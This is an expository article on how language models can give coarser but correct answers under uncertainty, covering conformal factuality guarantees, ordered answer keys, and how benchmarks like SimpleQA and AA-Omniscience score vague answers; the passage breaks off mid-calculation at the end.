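Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv studied a simpler rule for images in *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024), two years before their paper on language models. In their example, a classifier looks at a brain scan and assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumor types. A system that can only name a type or abstain would abstain at any threshold above 0.33, even though a doctor would want to know that the tumor has a 0.99 probability of being malignant.

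The Climbing rule starts at the most probable exact class and moves up the tree until it reaches a class whose probability meets the threshold. In one example, a classifier wrongly labels a photo "golden retriever" with a confidence of 0.29. Any threshold above 0.29 makes the rule climb to a broader label that is correct.

Raising the threshold can only move Climbing's answer up a single path. Every label above a correct label is also correct, so a higher threshold never turns a right answer into a wrong one. A rule that instead searches the whole tree for the most specific label that scores over the threshold lacks this property, because raising the threshold can move its answer to another branch.

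Goren and colleagues measure retained information as

coverage = 1 − log(classes under the label) ÷ log(classes in the whole tree)

An exact class scores 1, the root scores 0, and "animal" in the four-class tree scores 0.5. One ImageNet classifier was wrong 13% of the time when it always named an exact class. With Climbing and a threshold of 0.77, it was wrong 4% of the time and kept 80% of the information.

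Across 1,115 classifiers, Climbing improved a combined measure of error and coverage by about 15% compared with plain abstention, while the tree-searching rule improved it by 7%. However, Climbing had an advantage because it was the only method that used recalibrated probabilities. In the paper's appendix, where all the methods use the same recalibration, the improvements are 12.5% for Climbing and 11.1% for the tree-searching rule, so most of Climbing's lead came from better probabilities rather than from how it moves through the tree.

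Goren and colleagues set the threshold using labeled images. For each image, they find the lowest threshold that would have made the answer correct, then they sort these values and choose one near the top. With 5,000 labeled images and a target accuracy of 99%, their method kept 40% of the information, compared with 22% for the method from *Hedging Your Bets*.

This way of choosing a threshold comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. In its usual form, the method outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the guarantee to errors that differ in size. One of their examples moves to more general labels in the ImageNet tree and penalizes labels by their distance from the correct one. Label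 trees have become a standard example in this field. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses poodle, dog and animal, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) tests its method on a three-level tree.

### Every statement defines a set

Language models have no ready-made tree, and nobody can list all the sentences that might answer a question. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to apply conformal prediction anyway. They observed that every statement y defines an entailment set E(y), which contains all the statements that entail y.

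1. A statement y counts as correct if the true reference answer, y*, entails it.
2. By the definition of E(y), this happens exactly when y* is a member of E(y).
3. A guarantee that E(y) contains y* 80% of the time is therefore also a guarantee that y is correct 80% of the time. Conformal prediction supplies guarantees of the first kind.
4. Making y vaguer enlarges E(y). If A entails B, everything that entails A also entails B, so E(B) includes all of E(A).

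The paper illustrates this with the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The reference answer is Sinking Spring Farm, in Hodgenville, Kentucky. If a model answers "Louisville, Kentucky", the entailment set of that answer contains every statement that places the birth in Louisville, which excludes the reference. If the system backs off to "Kentucky", the set grows to include every statement that places the birth anywhere in Kentucky, including the reference, so the answer is correct. The system prints only the statement and doesn't need to write out these sets.

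It remains to decide how far to back off. Mohri and Hashimoto give each calibration question a score, which is the lowest threshold at which the answer is correct and stays correct at every higher threshold. The second condition matters because a model may write a faulty ladder, in which a later version is false although an earlier one was true. With n calibration questions and an error limit of α, the rule is to use the score in position

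k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

counting from the smallest.

### Nine questions and a 20% error limit

Suppose a system has a specificity ladder for each question and states the most specific version whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Its operator will accept errors in 20% of answers and has nine questions with known answers. The scores, invented for this example and sorted, are:

0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.60, **0.74**, 0.93

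The last question has a high score because the model was confident in something false. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth smallest score, 0.74, is the threshold. On the invented ladder for Amelia Earhart, this threshold again gives "born in 1897".

The proof uses the rank of the new question's score, which nobody can compute without knowing the answer. If the new question is exchangeable with the other nine, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. In eight of these ten cases, the score is no higher than 0.74, so the threshold is high enough to make the answer correct. The chance of a correct answer is therefore at least 80%.

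The theorem states this for any n and any α of at least 1/(n + 1):

1 − α ≤ P(correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit keeps the method from being much more cautious than the operator asked, but it holds only if every step on the ladders is an entailment. With nine questions, the chance of a correct answer is between 80% and 90%, and with 999 it is between 80% and 80.1%.

The proof doesn't require good confidence scores. If the scores are poor, some false claims will have high confidence, which raises the threshold and makes the answers vaguer, but the guarantee still holds. Stricter error limits require more data. With only nine scores and a limit of 5%, the rule would use the tenth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to withhold every claim. A 5% limit requires at least 19 questions.

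### The implementation only deletes

The theorem covers any way of making an answer less specific, including replacing a birthplace with successively broader locations. Mohri and Hashimoto built a simpler method. They asked GPT-4 a question, had it split its answer into atomic claims, gave each claim a confidence score, deleted the low-scoring claims and had GPT-4 merge the rest into a new answer.

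For their main confidence score, they sampled five more answers to the same question and had GPT-4 check whether each supported or contradicted the claim. They also tried asking GPT-4 directly how confident it was in each claim.

Deletion fits the theorem because "A and B" entails "A", so a shorter list of claims is a less specific answer. It also makes calibration less work. An answer is correct if all its claims are, so a person can check each claim once instead of checking every shortened version of the text. For an individual claim, however, deletion allows only two levels of detail, the full claim or nothing. GPT-4 wrote that the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy was born on July 30, 1942, in Toronto, and the filtered biography omits his birth entirely. A system that could make claims less specific would have tried "born in 1942" and "born in the 1940s" before deleting the date. Later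 methods rewrite doubtful claims instead of deleting them, or choose a level of detail for each claim in a long text.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their system on 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labeled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. They treated unverifiable claims as failures and counted an answer as fully correct only if every remaining claim passed.

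| Dataset | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, using names from Min and colleagues' test | 25–30% | 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions, real queries to Google | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 75% | 95% | about a tenth for a gain of some 15 points |

The figure for biographies is a range because it is 30% in the paper's introduction and about 25% in its results section. All these percentages are uncertain by several points because each dataset had only 50 prompts. The low starting figure for biographies understates GPT-4's accuracy, since a single false claim makes a long answer count as wrong.

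At the 80% setting, the system removed about half the claims from most biographies, rather than simply keeping the easy answers and discarding the hard ones. It did remove some answers entirely. GPT-4 had written a paragraph about Luis Guillermo Rivera, whom it described as a Colombian high jumper, and the filtered version says only that the system is uncertain and recommends a search engine.

Deletion causes another problem when claims depend on each other. In an example from *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025), the filter removed the second step of a geometry solution but kept the third, which refers to it. Every remaining step was true, but a reader could no longer follow the argument. The paper's method maps which steps rely on which and keeps a step only with the steps that support it. At a 90% target, it retained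 at least 80% of the claims.

### Right on average

The guarantee applies to prompts on average, not to each prompt or each kind of prompt. Suppose 90% of users ask about famous people and get fully correct answers 85% of the time, while the other 10% ask about obscure people and get them 35% of the time. The average is 80%, so an 80% guarantee holds even though the second group gets answers with at least one error 65% of the time.

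Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this limitation, and Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found evidence that it matters. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, they report that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. They also found the filter deleted too much. On medical questions with a 90% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's repetition score kept only 24% of claims on average, and a score that Cherian and colleagues trained for the purpose kept 39%.

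Cherian and colleagues propose keeping the details and weakening the guarantee of correctness. Their system picks a target level of correctness for each prompt that should preserve at least 70% of the claims, and reports it to the user. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target would have removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. As with hedging, the user sees that the answer is uncertain, but can't tell which claim is doubtful because the single number covers the whole answer.

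The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration questions, whereas an operator usually collects one set and keeps using it. A formula in Goren and colleagues' proof gives how much the true rate of correct answers varies between sets. With nine calibration questions and a 20% error limit, there is about a one in five chance that this rate is below 70%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts into calibration and test halves, the rate of correct answers on the test half had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

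Finally, the calibration questions have to resemble those users ask, and the model has to stay the same. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Mohri and Hashimoto's labeled GPT-4 claims to set thresholds, then applied those thresholds to answers from smaller open models. The share of fully correct answers sometimes fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. An operator who replaces the model therefore needs new labels.

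### An empty answer never fails

An answer with no claims counts as correct because it contains no false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem depends on this. It requires that the highest threshold always produce such an answer, because otherwise some questions might have no safe threshold. In *Hedging Your Bets*, "entity" similarly ensures that every accuracy floor is reachable.

A high rate of correct answers can therefore hide a lot of silence. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, separate the two with a simple identity:

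P(fully supported) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(fully supported, if not empty)

One experiment applied claim deletion to answers that GPT-6 Luna wrote after searching Wikipedia. At a 95% target on Natural Questions, only 17.2% of answers still contained any claims, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. Because empty answers count as fully supported, about 98% of all answers met that standard, but 83% of all answers were empty. The share of answers that were both non-empty and fully supported fell from 65% before deletion to 15% after it.

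The test was especially hard for the method. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by how closely they resembled the retrieved passages, a crude guide to whether a claim is true. They also calibrated on only 30 questions at a time. At a 95% target, the rule then uses the highest of the 30 scores, so a single false claim with a high score can set a threshold that leaves most answers empty. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 51% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were not left empty, and 96% of those were fully supported.

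In other cases, the non-empty answers fall well short of the target. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports two cases in which only 78% and 72% of these answers were fully supported.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of answers that are not empty and the share of those that are fully correct. These figures reveal when a system deletes too much, but they would not reveal when it makes claims too general, because "Earhart was born" is neither empty nor false.

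## Grading answers at several levels of detail, from 2024

Deng and colleagues could give credit for "dog" because their tree listed every broader label for a golden retriever. Tests of factual knowledge rarely have such a tree. They usually compare a model's answer with a single reference answer, so they can mark a true answer wrong because it is less specific.

Suppose the question is when Barack Obama was born and the answer key is "August 4, 1961". The answer "1961" fails an exact match. A common, more lenient test, the F1 score, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. "1961" has one of the key's three words and scores 0.5. The false answer "August 14, 1961" has two of the three and scores 0.67.

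Yona and colleagues cite human evaluations suggesting that differences in granularity explain 10–15% of the cases in which word matching and human graders disagree. Adding "1961" to a list of accepted answers would make the year count as correct, but a model would then get no extra credit for giving the exact day.

### Ordered answer keys

Yona and colleagues' alternative is GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". Each question gets an ordered key, from the most specific correct answer to the least specific. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the first level might contain "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", the second "London" and the third "UK". Grading then takes two steps:

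1. Find the most specific level, i, that the model's answer matches.
2. Score the answer on two measures. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any level and 0 if it matches none. Informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), or 0 if nothing matches.

The parameter λ sets how quickly credit falls as answers get coarser.

| Answer | Level | Accuracy | Informativeness, λ = 0.5 | Informativeness, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
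| The Barbican | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| London | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| UK | 3 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Manchester | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights depend only on how many levels the key happens to list, which other measures of informativeness try to avoid.

### How the 12,452 keys came about

Writing ordered keys by hand would be slow, so Yona and colleagues automated it. They started with EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from facts in the public database Wikidata, and dropped question types whose answers were already coarse, such as which continent a place is in. This left sixteen types of questions about people, places, companies and similar subjects, none with dates as answers.

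For each question, the researchers looked up short Wikidata descriptions of the things named in the question and the answer. For example, the answer to who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English is Michael Madhusudan Dutta, whom Wikidata describes as a "Bengali poet and dramatist". The researchers then had PaLM 2-L, a large Google model from 2023, use the descriptions to write a list of answers from finest to coarsest. A coarser answer in this example could be "an Indian poet". They instructed the model to stop before reaching trivial answers such as "a person".

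In about 30% of cases, a name matched several Wikidata entries, and the researchers used the one with the lowest identification number. This works for Berlin, where it picks the German capital over towns in Massachusetts and Maryland, but for the question of who wrote *Enduring Love*, it picks a 2004 film instead of the novel. The researchers used a language model to check whether the descriptions fitted the questions and removed the 1,409 questions that failed. The finished dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each.

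Yona and colleagues checked 124 of these questions, with 358 answers, by hand. Every answer was factually correct. In 6% of cases, an answer was trivial. For example, when the question asks which label represents the singer Sarah Buxton, the key includes "a music label". Another 9% had the levels in the wrong order. For the owner of the Eccles Coliseum, the key lists "a public university" before "a public university in Utah", so the vaguer answer scores higher. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use a cleaned version with 10,038 questions, about a fifth fewer than the original.

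GRANOLA's method for matching answers is cruder than its answer keys. It still uses the F1 score to decide whether an answer matches a level, and one of the paper's examples counts "London" as a match for "London Borough of Sutton" with a score of 0.40, so the threshold must be lower than that. With a threshold that low, "a British playwright" would match "an American playwright", the second-level answer for the author of *The Adding Machine*, because half the words are the same without the articles.

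Yona and colleagues tested whether BLEURT, a measure of similarity in meaning, could replace the ordered keys. They used it to compare PaLM 2-L's answers with the original, most specific references. Answers that matched the reference averaged 0.83, correct but coarser answers 0.28, and wrong answers 0.26, so the scores barely separated the last two groups.

### Stating what the samples share

An ordered key only helps a model that gives coarser answers, and ordinary models rarely did. Yona and colleagues therefore also proposed a way to produce them, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG):

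1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Give them to a language model, with instructions to return the most specific answer that is consistent with all of them.
3. If the samples have nothing meaningful in common, answer "I don't know".

In the prompt's example, the sampled answers for a birthplace are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, and the correct output is Germany, whereas a majority vote would have returned Hamburg. ChatGPT gave three birth dates for Mark Bils, which become "1958".

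The method needs no confidence score or list of levels. When the aggregation works, every sample entails the output, so disagreement among the samples determines how much detail is removed. A single sample is left unchanged. More samples, or more randomness in sampling, produce more disagreement and vaguer answers. These two settings therefore control the level of detail as a threshold would, but without the guaranteed error rate that Mohri and Hashimoto's calibration provides. One stray sample can also remove a lot of detail. If nineteen samples give Hamburg and one gives Bonn, a strict reading of the instruction still produces Germany.

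### Results on PaLM 2

The experiments used two sizes of PaLM 2, an older model, so the results are not a guide to current models. With ordinary decoding, accuracy was about 5 points higher when a match at any level of detail counted as correct than when only the finest level did. The models mostly gave specific answers, right or wrong, so the coarser levels added few matches. With DRAG, the gain was nearly 20 points.

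The paper breaks down the answers from PaLM 2-M, the smaller of the two models. The baselines below are ordinary decoding and a prompt that let the model answer or say "I don't know".

| PaLM 2-M | Wrong | Correct but coarse | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 50% | about 5% | 0% |
| "I don't know" prompt | 37% | about 5% | 20% |
| DRAG | 35% | 20% | 7% |

The "I don't know" prompt and DRAG removed a similar number of errors, but the prompt mostly made the model abstain, while DRAG mostly made its answers coarser. Instructing the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty worked about as well as the "I don't know" prompt, again because the model abstained, this time on 21% of questions.

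GRANOLA leaves abstentions out of accuracy and counts them as zero informativeness. In the numbers above, DRAG produced answers to 93 of every 100 questions, and 58 were right, an accuracy of 62%. The "I don't know" prompt produced 80 answers, of which 43 were right, or 54%. A model that answered one easy question correctly and declined all the others would score 100%, so accuracy means little without the informativeness score.

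Yona and colleagues report that DRAG also improved informativeness, but this depends on the value of λ, which they don't give. DRAG gave the most specific correct answer slightly less often than ordinary decoding did (38% against 43%), but gave coarser correct answers more often. Its average informativeness works out at about 0.48 with λ = 0.5, against 0.46 for ordinary decoding, but drops to 0.43 against 0.45 with λ = 1.

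Yona and colleagues sorted the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Under DRAG, accuracy against the most specific answer fell steeply as subjects became more obscure, but accuracy against answers at any level of detail stayed fairly steady. The models seem to contain some information about obscure subjects, though it is less precise, but less specific answers are also easier to guess.

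### A retest on newer models

Ellinger and Groh tested DRAG in November 2026 on four newer open models with between 1.2 and 31 billion parameters. They asked the models for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people. Their score gives −1 for any error, 0 for an abstention and between 0 and 1 for a correct answer, depending on how much it narrows the possibilities. With 20 samples per question, DRAG scored higher than the models' ordinary answers in six of eight comparisons, one of them by a very small margin.

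On dates, DRAG cut the accuracy of Ministral 3 3B from 38% to 23%. The researchers inspected outputs from the smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, and found that some repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining the samples. The aggregation step requires some reasoning, which a very small model may be unable to do. Yona and colleagues had used much larger models.

A far simpler method did better on dates for three of the four models. Ellinger and Groh shortened every date to a fixed level of detail. For Ministral that level was the year, and its accuracy rose from 38% to 75%. Gemma 4 31B rose from 50% to 83% with the same method. Many of the wrong dates contained a correct year. The comparison favors this method, because the researchers chose the level after seeing which one scored best on the test. The method also removes every correct day and month, and it needs a ready-made set of levels,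 such as day, month and year, which most facts don't have.

### SimpleQA and the bare year

GRANOLA did not become the usual way to grade factual questions. In late 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that quickly became a standard test. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. An answer counts as not attempted if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it.

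By that definition, answering a question about a full date with only the year does not count as an attempt and gets the same grade as "I don't know".

The instructions for the grading model are less consistent. One example asks for the names of Obama's children, with "Malia and Sasha" as the key. The answer "Malia" alone is graded incorrect, but naming Malia and expressing uncertainty about the other child is graded not attempted. The answer "more than 50k" is also graded not attempted when the key is 120k. Grice's maxim of quantity offers one way to reconcile these grades. Answering "Malia" to a question about several children falsely implies that there are no others to name, whereas giving only the year when asked for a date implies nothing false about the day. The instructions don't mention this distinction, however, so a grading model could easily follow the "Malia" example and mark the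 year incorrect.

There is some evidence that coarse dates do count as errors. To check the reference answers, OpenAI had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect. Wei and colleagues read the 56 and agreed that 41 were incorrect. Seven of the 41 were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for the month and year.

This strictness is defensible because SimpleQA's writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" rather than just "when". Each question therefore specifies how much detail the answer needs, and a year doesn't answer a question about a day. Single, indisputable answers also make grading easy and reliable. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on only two. But the score doesn't distinguish a model that can give only the correct year from one that can't give any part of the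 date.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's cleaned set of 1,000 of these questions, keeps the three grades. It changes the treatment of inexact answers in two ways but adds no category for coarse ones, although Yona was also lead author on the GRANOLA paper.

- Numerical keys now come with an acceptable range. The key 8,282 accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so a model that rounds to 8,300 gets full credit. "Around 100k" for a key of 120k is still not attempted.
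- An answer that lists several candidates without choosing one is now not attempted. The original instructions called such an answer incorrect.

Dates have no such range. One question asks for the day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born, and the answer key says June 24, 1896. An answer of "1896" would still be graded "not attempted" at best.

Other groups write their own grading instructions, which again change how coarse answers are graded. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, found that the original grader too readily marked bad answers "not attempted" and made it stricter. The SimpleQA grader in *Cortex* (2026) marks incomplete answers as incorrect, but marks answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. Taken literally, these instructions could make "1896" incorrect and "some time in the past" not attempted, so the model would score better with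 the vaguer answer.

### A partial grade worth nothing

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, grades answers at the wrong level of detail as partially correct. The other grades are correct, incorrect and not attempted. In the paper's example, the question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and "25" is partially correct.

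The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Partial answers count only in the denominator, as abstentions do, so they score zero. The benchmark's other main measure, the hallucination rate, is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that are not correct, so partial answers and abstentions affect it equally.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Its score is 0 and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it instead answers "I don't know" to 30 of the questions it got wrong, its score rises to 30 and its hallucination rate falls to 40%. If it gives less specific answers to those 30, and all of them are true and count as partial, the score and rate are the same as when it abstains. But if 4 of the 30 are false, the score is 26 and the hallucination rate is 48%, both worse than if it had abstained, even though it gave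 26 more true answers.

Not every coarse answer earns the partial grade. The definition requires an answer to be "nearly complete", and "the 1890s" probably doesn't qualify. The grading instructions mark "1.5" incorrect when the key is version 1.5.0 of the software library NumPy, because version numbers must match exactly. They also give the partial grade to answers with too much detail, such as "28.1 million" when the key is 28 million.

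The rules have changed little since. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of AA-Omniscience, 1.1, has 3,000 questions and the same four grades. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The formula doesn't show how much of this low rate comes from partial answers and how much from refusals.

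### What each answer is worth

The question about Racim's birth illustrates the incentives these rules create. In two hypothetical cases, a model is 86% sure of the year, but gives its best full date a 55% chance of being right in one case and a 30% chance in the other. The table shows the expected score for each kind of answer, assuming that the confidences are calibrated, that a grader treats the correct year as leniently as the rules allow, and that a full date with any error counts as wrong. The GRANOLA rows use a key with two levels, the full date and the year.

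| Rule | Full date, 55% sure | Full date, 30% sure | Year, 86% sure | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | **0.55** | **0.30** | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleQA F-score, for a model scoring 50 | **0.40** | **0.07** | −0.05 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience score | **0.10** | −0.40 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Penalty of 9 for an error | −3.50 | −6.00 | −1.26 | **0** |
| GRANOLA informativeness, λ = 0.5 | **0.55** | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0 |
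| GRANOLA informativeness, λ = 1 | **0.55** | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Ellinger and Groh's score | 0.10 | −0.40 | **0.32** | 0 |

Bold marks an answer that does at least as well as the answer in every other column. In the first four rows, the year is never the best choice, because a true year earns no points and a false one may lose points, so the year can't beat "I don't know". A harsher penalty discourages guessing, but it pushes the model toward abstaining, never toward a coarser answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might halve the penalty for errors, which would encourage guessing but wouldn't help the year either.

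The F-score row needs some explanation, because SimpleQA doesn't add up points. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the questions answered correctly out of all questions and out of those attempted. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, it comes to

F = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

Write D for the denominator, and consider a model that turns one abstention into a guess with a probability p of being right.

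1. Whether right or wrong, the guess raises D by 1, since n falls by 1 and 2c or 2i rises by 2.
2. A right guess also raises the numerator by 2, so the expected score is about (2c + 2p) ÷ (D + 1).
3. This is higher than 2c ÷ D whenever p is greater than c ÷ D, which is half of F.

Wei and colleagues point out that a guess always improves the expected F-score if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Usually a much lower chance is enough. For a model with an F-score of 50, the break-even point is 25%, because an error lowers the score by only a third as much as a correct answer raises it. In Haas and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%. Gemini attempted nearly everything and had an F-score of 55.6, while Claude's was 28.3. At that score, Claude would have gained from any guess with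 more than a 14% chance of being right.

Plain accuracy penalizes caution even more, because any guess beats an abstention. It is still a common way to report results, and Google DeepMind (2025) used it to describe the improvement on SimpleQA Verified from Gemini 2.5 Pro (54.5%) to Gemini 3 Pro (72.1%). On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI also prefers a simpler measure to the F-score, and since 27 August 2026 its prompt has included an instruction not to abstain. This is a sensible way to measure how much a model knows exactly, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when it knows something only roughly.

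Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate, a guess raises the index on average if it has more than about a 59% chance of being right, and below that the model should abstain. A partial answer again adds nothing compared with abstaining.

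### Paying for the year

Giving partial answers some credit would change this. On AA-Omniscience's scale, the year would score better than "I don't know" if a partial answer earned more than about 0.16 points, and better than the 55% guess if it earned more than about 0.28. Ellinger and Groh's score gives a correct year 0.54 points, because it measures how much of the uncertainty within a thousand-year span the answer removes. With the invented confidences for Amelia Earhart, the year would also be the best answer under their rule. Its expected score is 0.32, compared with 0.31 for the decade, 0.21 for the month and 0.10 for the full date.

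GRANOLA's informativeness measure also gives credit for the year, but it doesn't penalize errors, so a full date still has the higher expected score if the model is confident enough in it. The year scores higher only if exp(−λ) is greater than the date's probability divided by the year's, which for the 55% guess means a λ below about 0.45. Accuracy at any level, by contrast, always favors the vaguest answer in the key. Yona and colleagues report both measures, which avoids either extreme but leaves open how to weigh one against the other.

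Ordered keys are also a lot of work to write for questions whose answers don't have natural levels of detail. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) uses entailment instead. It turns the model's answer and the reference answer into full statements and estimates how likely each is to follow from the other. "Racim was born in 1896" follows from the full date but not the reverse, so the answer can receive a score between right and wrong. A grader would still have to decide how much credit to give one-way entailment, since "Racim was born" also follows from the full date.

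## How to tell whether a coarser claim still says anything

Vacuous claims like "Racim was born" are a bigger problem in long answers, because the model also determines how many claims there are. Min and colleagues' test measures factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, so a model can raise its score by adding claims that nobody would dispute.

### High scores for empty biographies

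Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how large this effect can be. They wrote a few biographies by hand in two bad styles, one full of obvious statements and the other repeating the same easy facts. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to generate many more examples in each style, then trained Mistral and the much older GPT-2 to write this way. The table gives the factual precision of the trained models' output with and without Core, the filter the paper proposes.

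| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's biographies of obvious claims score far higher than Mistral's normal ones, although GPT-2 is a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge. In another test, the researchers made about half the true claims in some biographies false, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones.

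Core comes in after a system has split a text into claims and before it checks them:

1. List some "bleached" claims that are true of almost any subject. For biographies, these might include "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous".
2. Drop every claim that a bleached claim entails.
3. Weight each remaining claim by how improbable it is, given the bleached claims.
4. Keep the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another.
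5. Check only those claims.

The fourth step removes repetition, because two paraphrases entail each other. It also stops a model from getting credit for the same fact at several levels of specificity. A text about the astronaut Michael Collins might yield the claims that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. Core counts only one of these, and more specific claims get higher weights.

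Listing alternatives doesn't improve a text's score under Core either. Suppose a text claims that a coin landed both heads and tails. If a system splits this into two claims, one of them is true and the text scores 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, because it is less probable than you would expect from its parts, and the text scores zero.

The filter is less useful against coarsening. The weights determine which claims to check, but every checked claim then counts the same. A biography gets as much credit for calling Collins a pilot as for naming Apollo 11. A system could therefore make every claim just specific enough for Core to keep and still score well. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* warns that vagueness alone could make weak systems look trustworthy, and recommends reporting how much specificity an answer retains alongside the share of its claims that the evidence supports.

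### Answering without the name

When Yona and colleagues checked their ordered answer keys by hand, they called an answer trivial if someone could produce it from the question with the name removed. For example, someone who sees only "Where was [X] born?" could answer "Earth", but not "England".

This rule is easy to apply and needs no numbers. It works as a minimum standard but can't rank the answers that pass. The key for the author of *The Adding Machine* ends with "a playwright", which passes because the question mentions only an author. But "a playwright" isn't much more informative than "an author", which would fail.

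Ellinger and Groh's results show why a minimum standard is necessary. They compared four models with a baseline that gave a generic answer to every question, such as "an author" to any question about who wrote something. They ranked a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. If both answers were correct, the more specific one won. The generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, before and after they trained the models to adjust their level of detail.

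A generic answer such as "an author" is always true, so it loses only when the model's answer is both correct and more specific. For Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four models, this happened on 25% of questions before training and 32% after. A rule that always ranks true answers above detailed ones will favor the generic answer unless the model is right most of the time. Measures that score each claim can avoid this by giving vacuous claims a zero.

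### Measuring surprise

Core's weights come from conditional pointwise mutual information, which measures how much learning one statement raises the probability of another, given some background knowledge H. For statements x and y, it is

log [P(x and y | H) ÷ (P(x | H) × P(y | H))]

To measure how informative a single claim c is, Core compares the claim with itself:

1. "c and c" is just c, so the top of the fraction is P(c | H).
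2. The bottom is P(c | H) × P(c | H).
3. The fraction simplifies to 1 ÷ P(c | H), and the measure becomes −log P(c | H).

This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, calculated from the claim's probability given the background. The score is in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A claim that is certain given the background scores zero, and coarsening a claim can never raise its score.

In practice, scores can break this rule because the probabilities are estimates. Core gets them from a small language model trained to estimate how probable one sentence is given another. Such models work best on short texts, so Core gives the model one bleached claim at a time and keeps the lowest score.

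The estimate must also not depend on which facts the small model learned in training. If it has learned that Amelia Earhart was born in 1897, it will give that claim a probability near 1, making a true and useful claim look uninformative. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) avoids this by replacing people's names with "PersonX" before scoring. The informativeness scores fell steadily as the paper's method made answers broader. When the researchers instead prompted a Llama model to rewrite its answers until it was confident enough, the scores tended to drop straight to a low level.

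### Counting the people who fit

Goren and colleagues replace the estimated probability with a count. They remove the subject from a claim, so that "Alan Turing was born in London" becomes the condition "born in London", and count how many people meet it. The measure has the same form as the one they used for image labels:

I = 1 − log(people who fit the claim) ÷ log(all people)

The same formula works for cities, books or any other type of entity. An AI agent gets the counts by querying Wikidata, which lists 12,352,844 people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so

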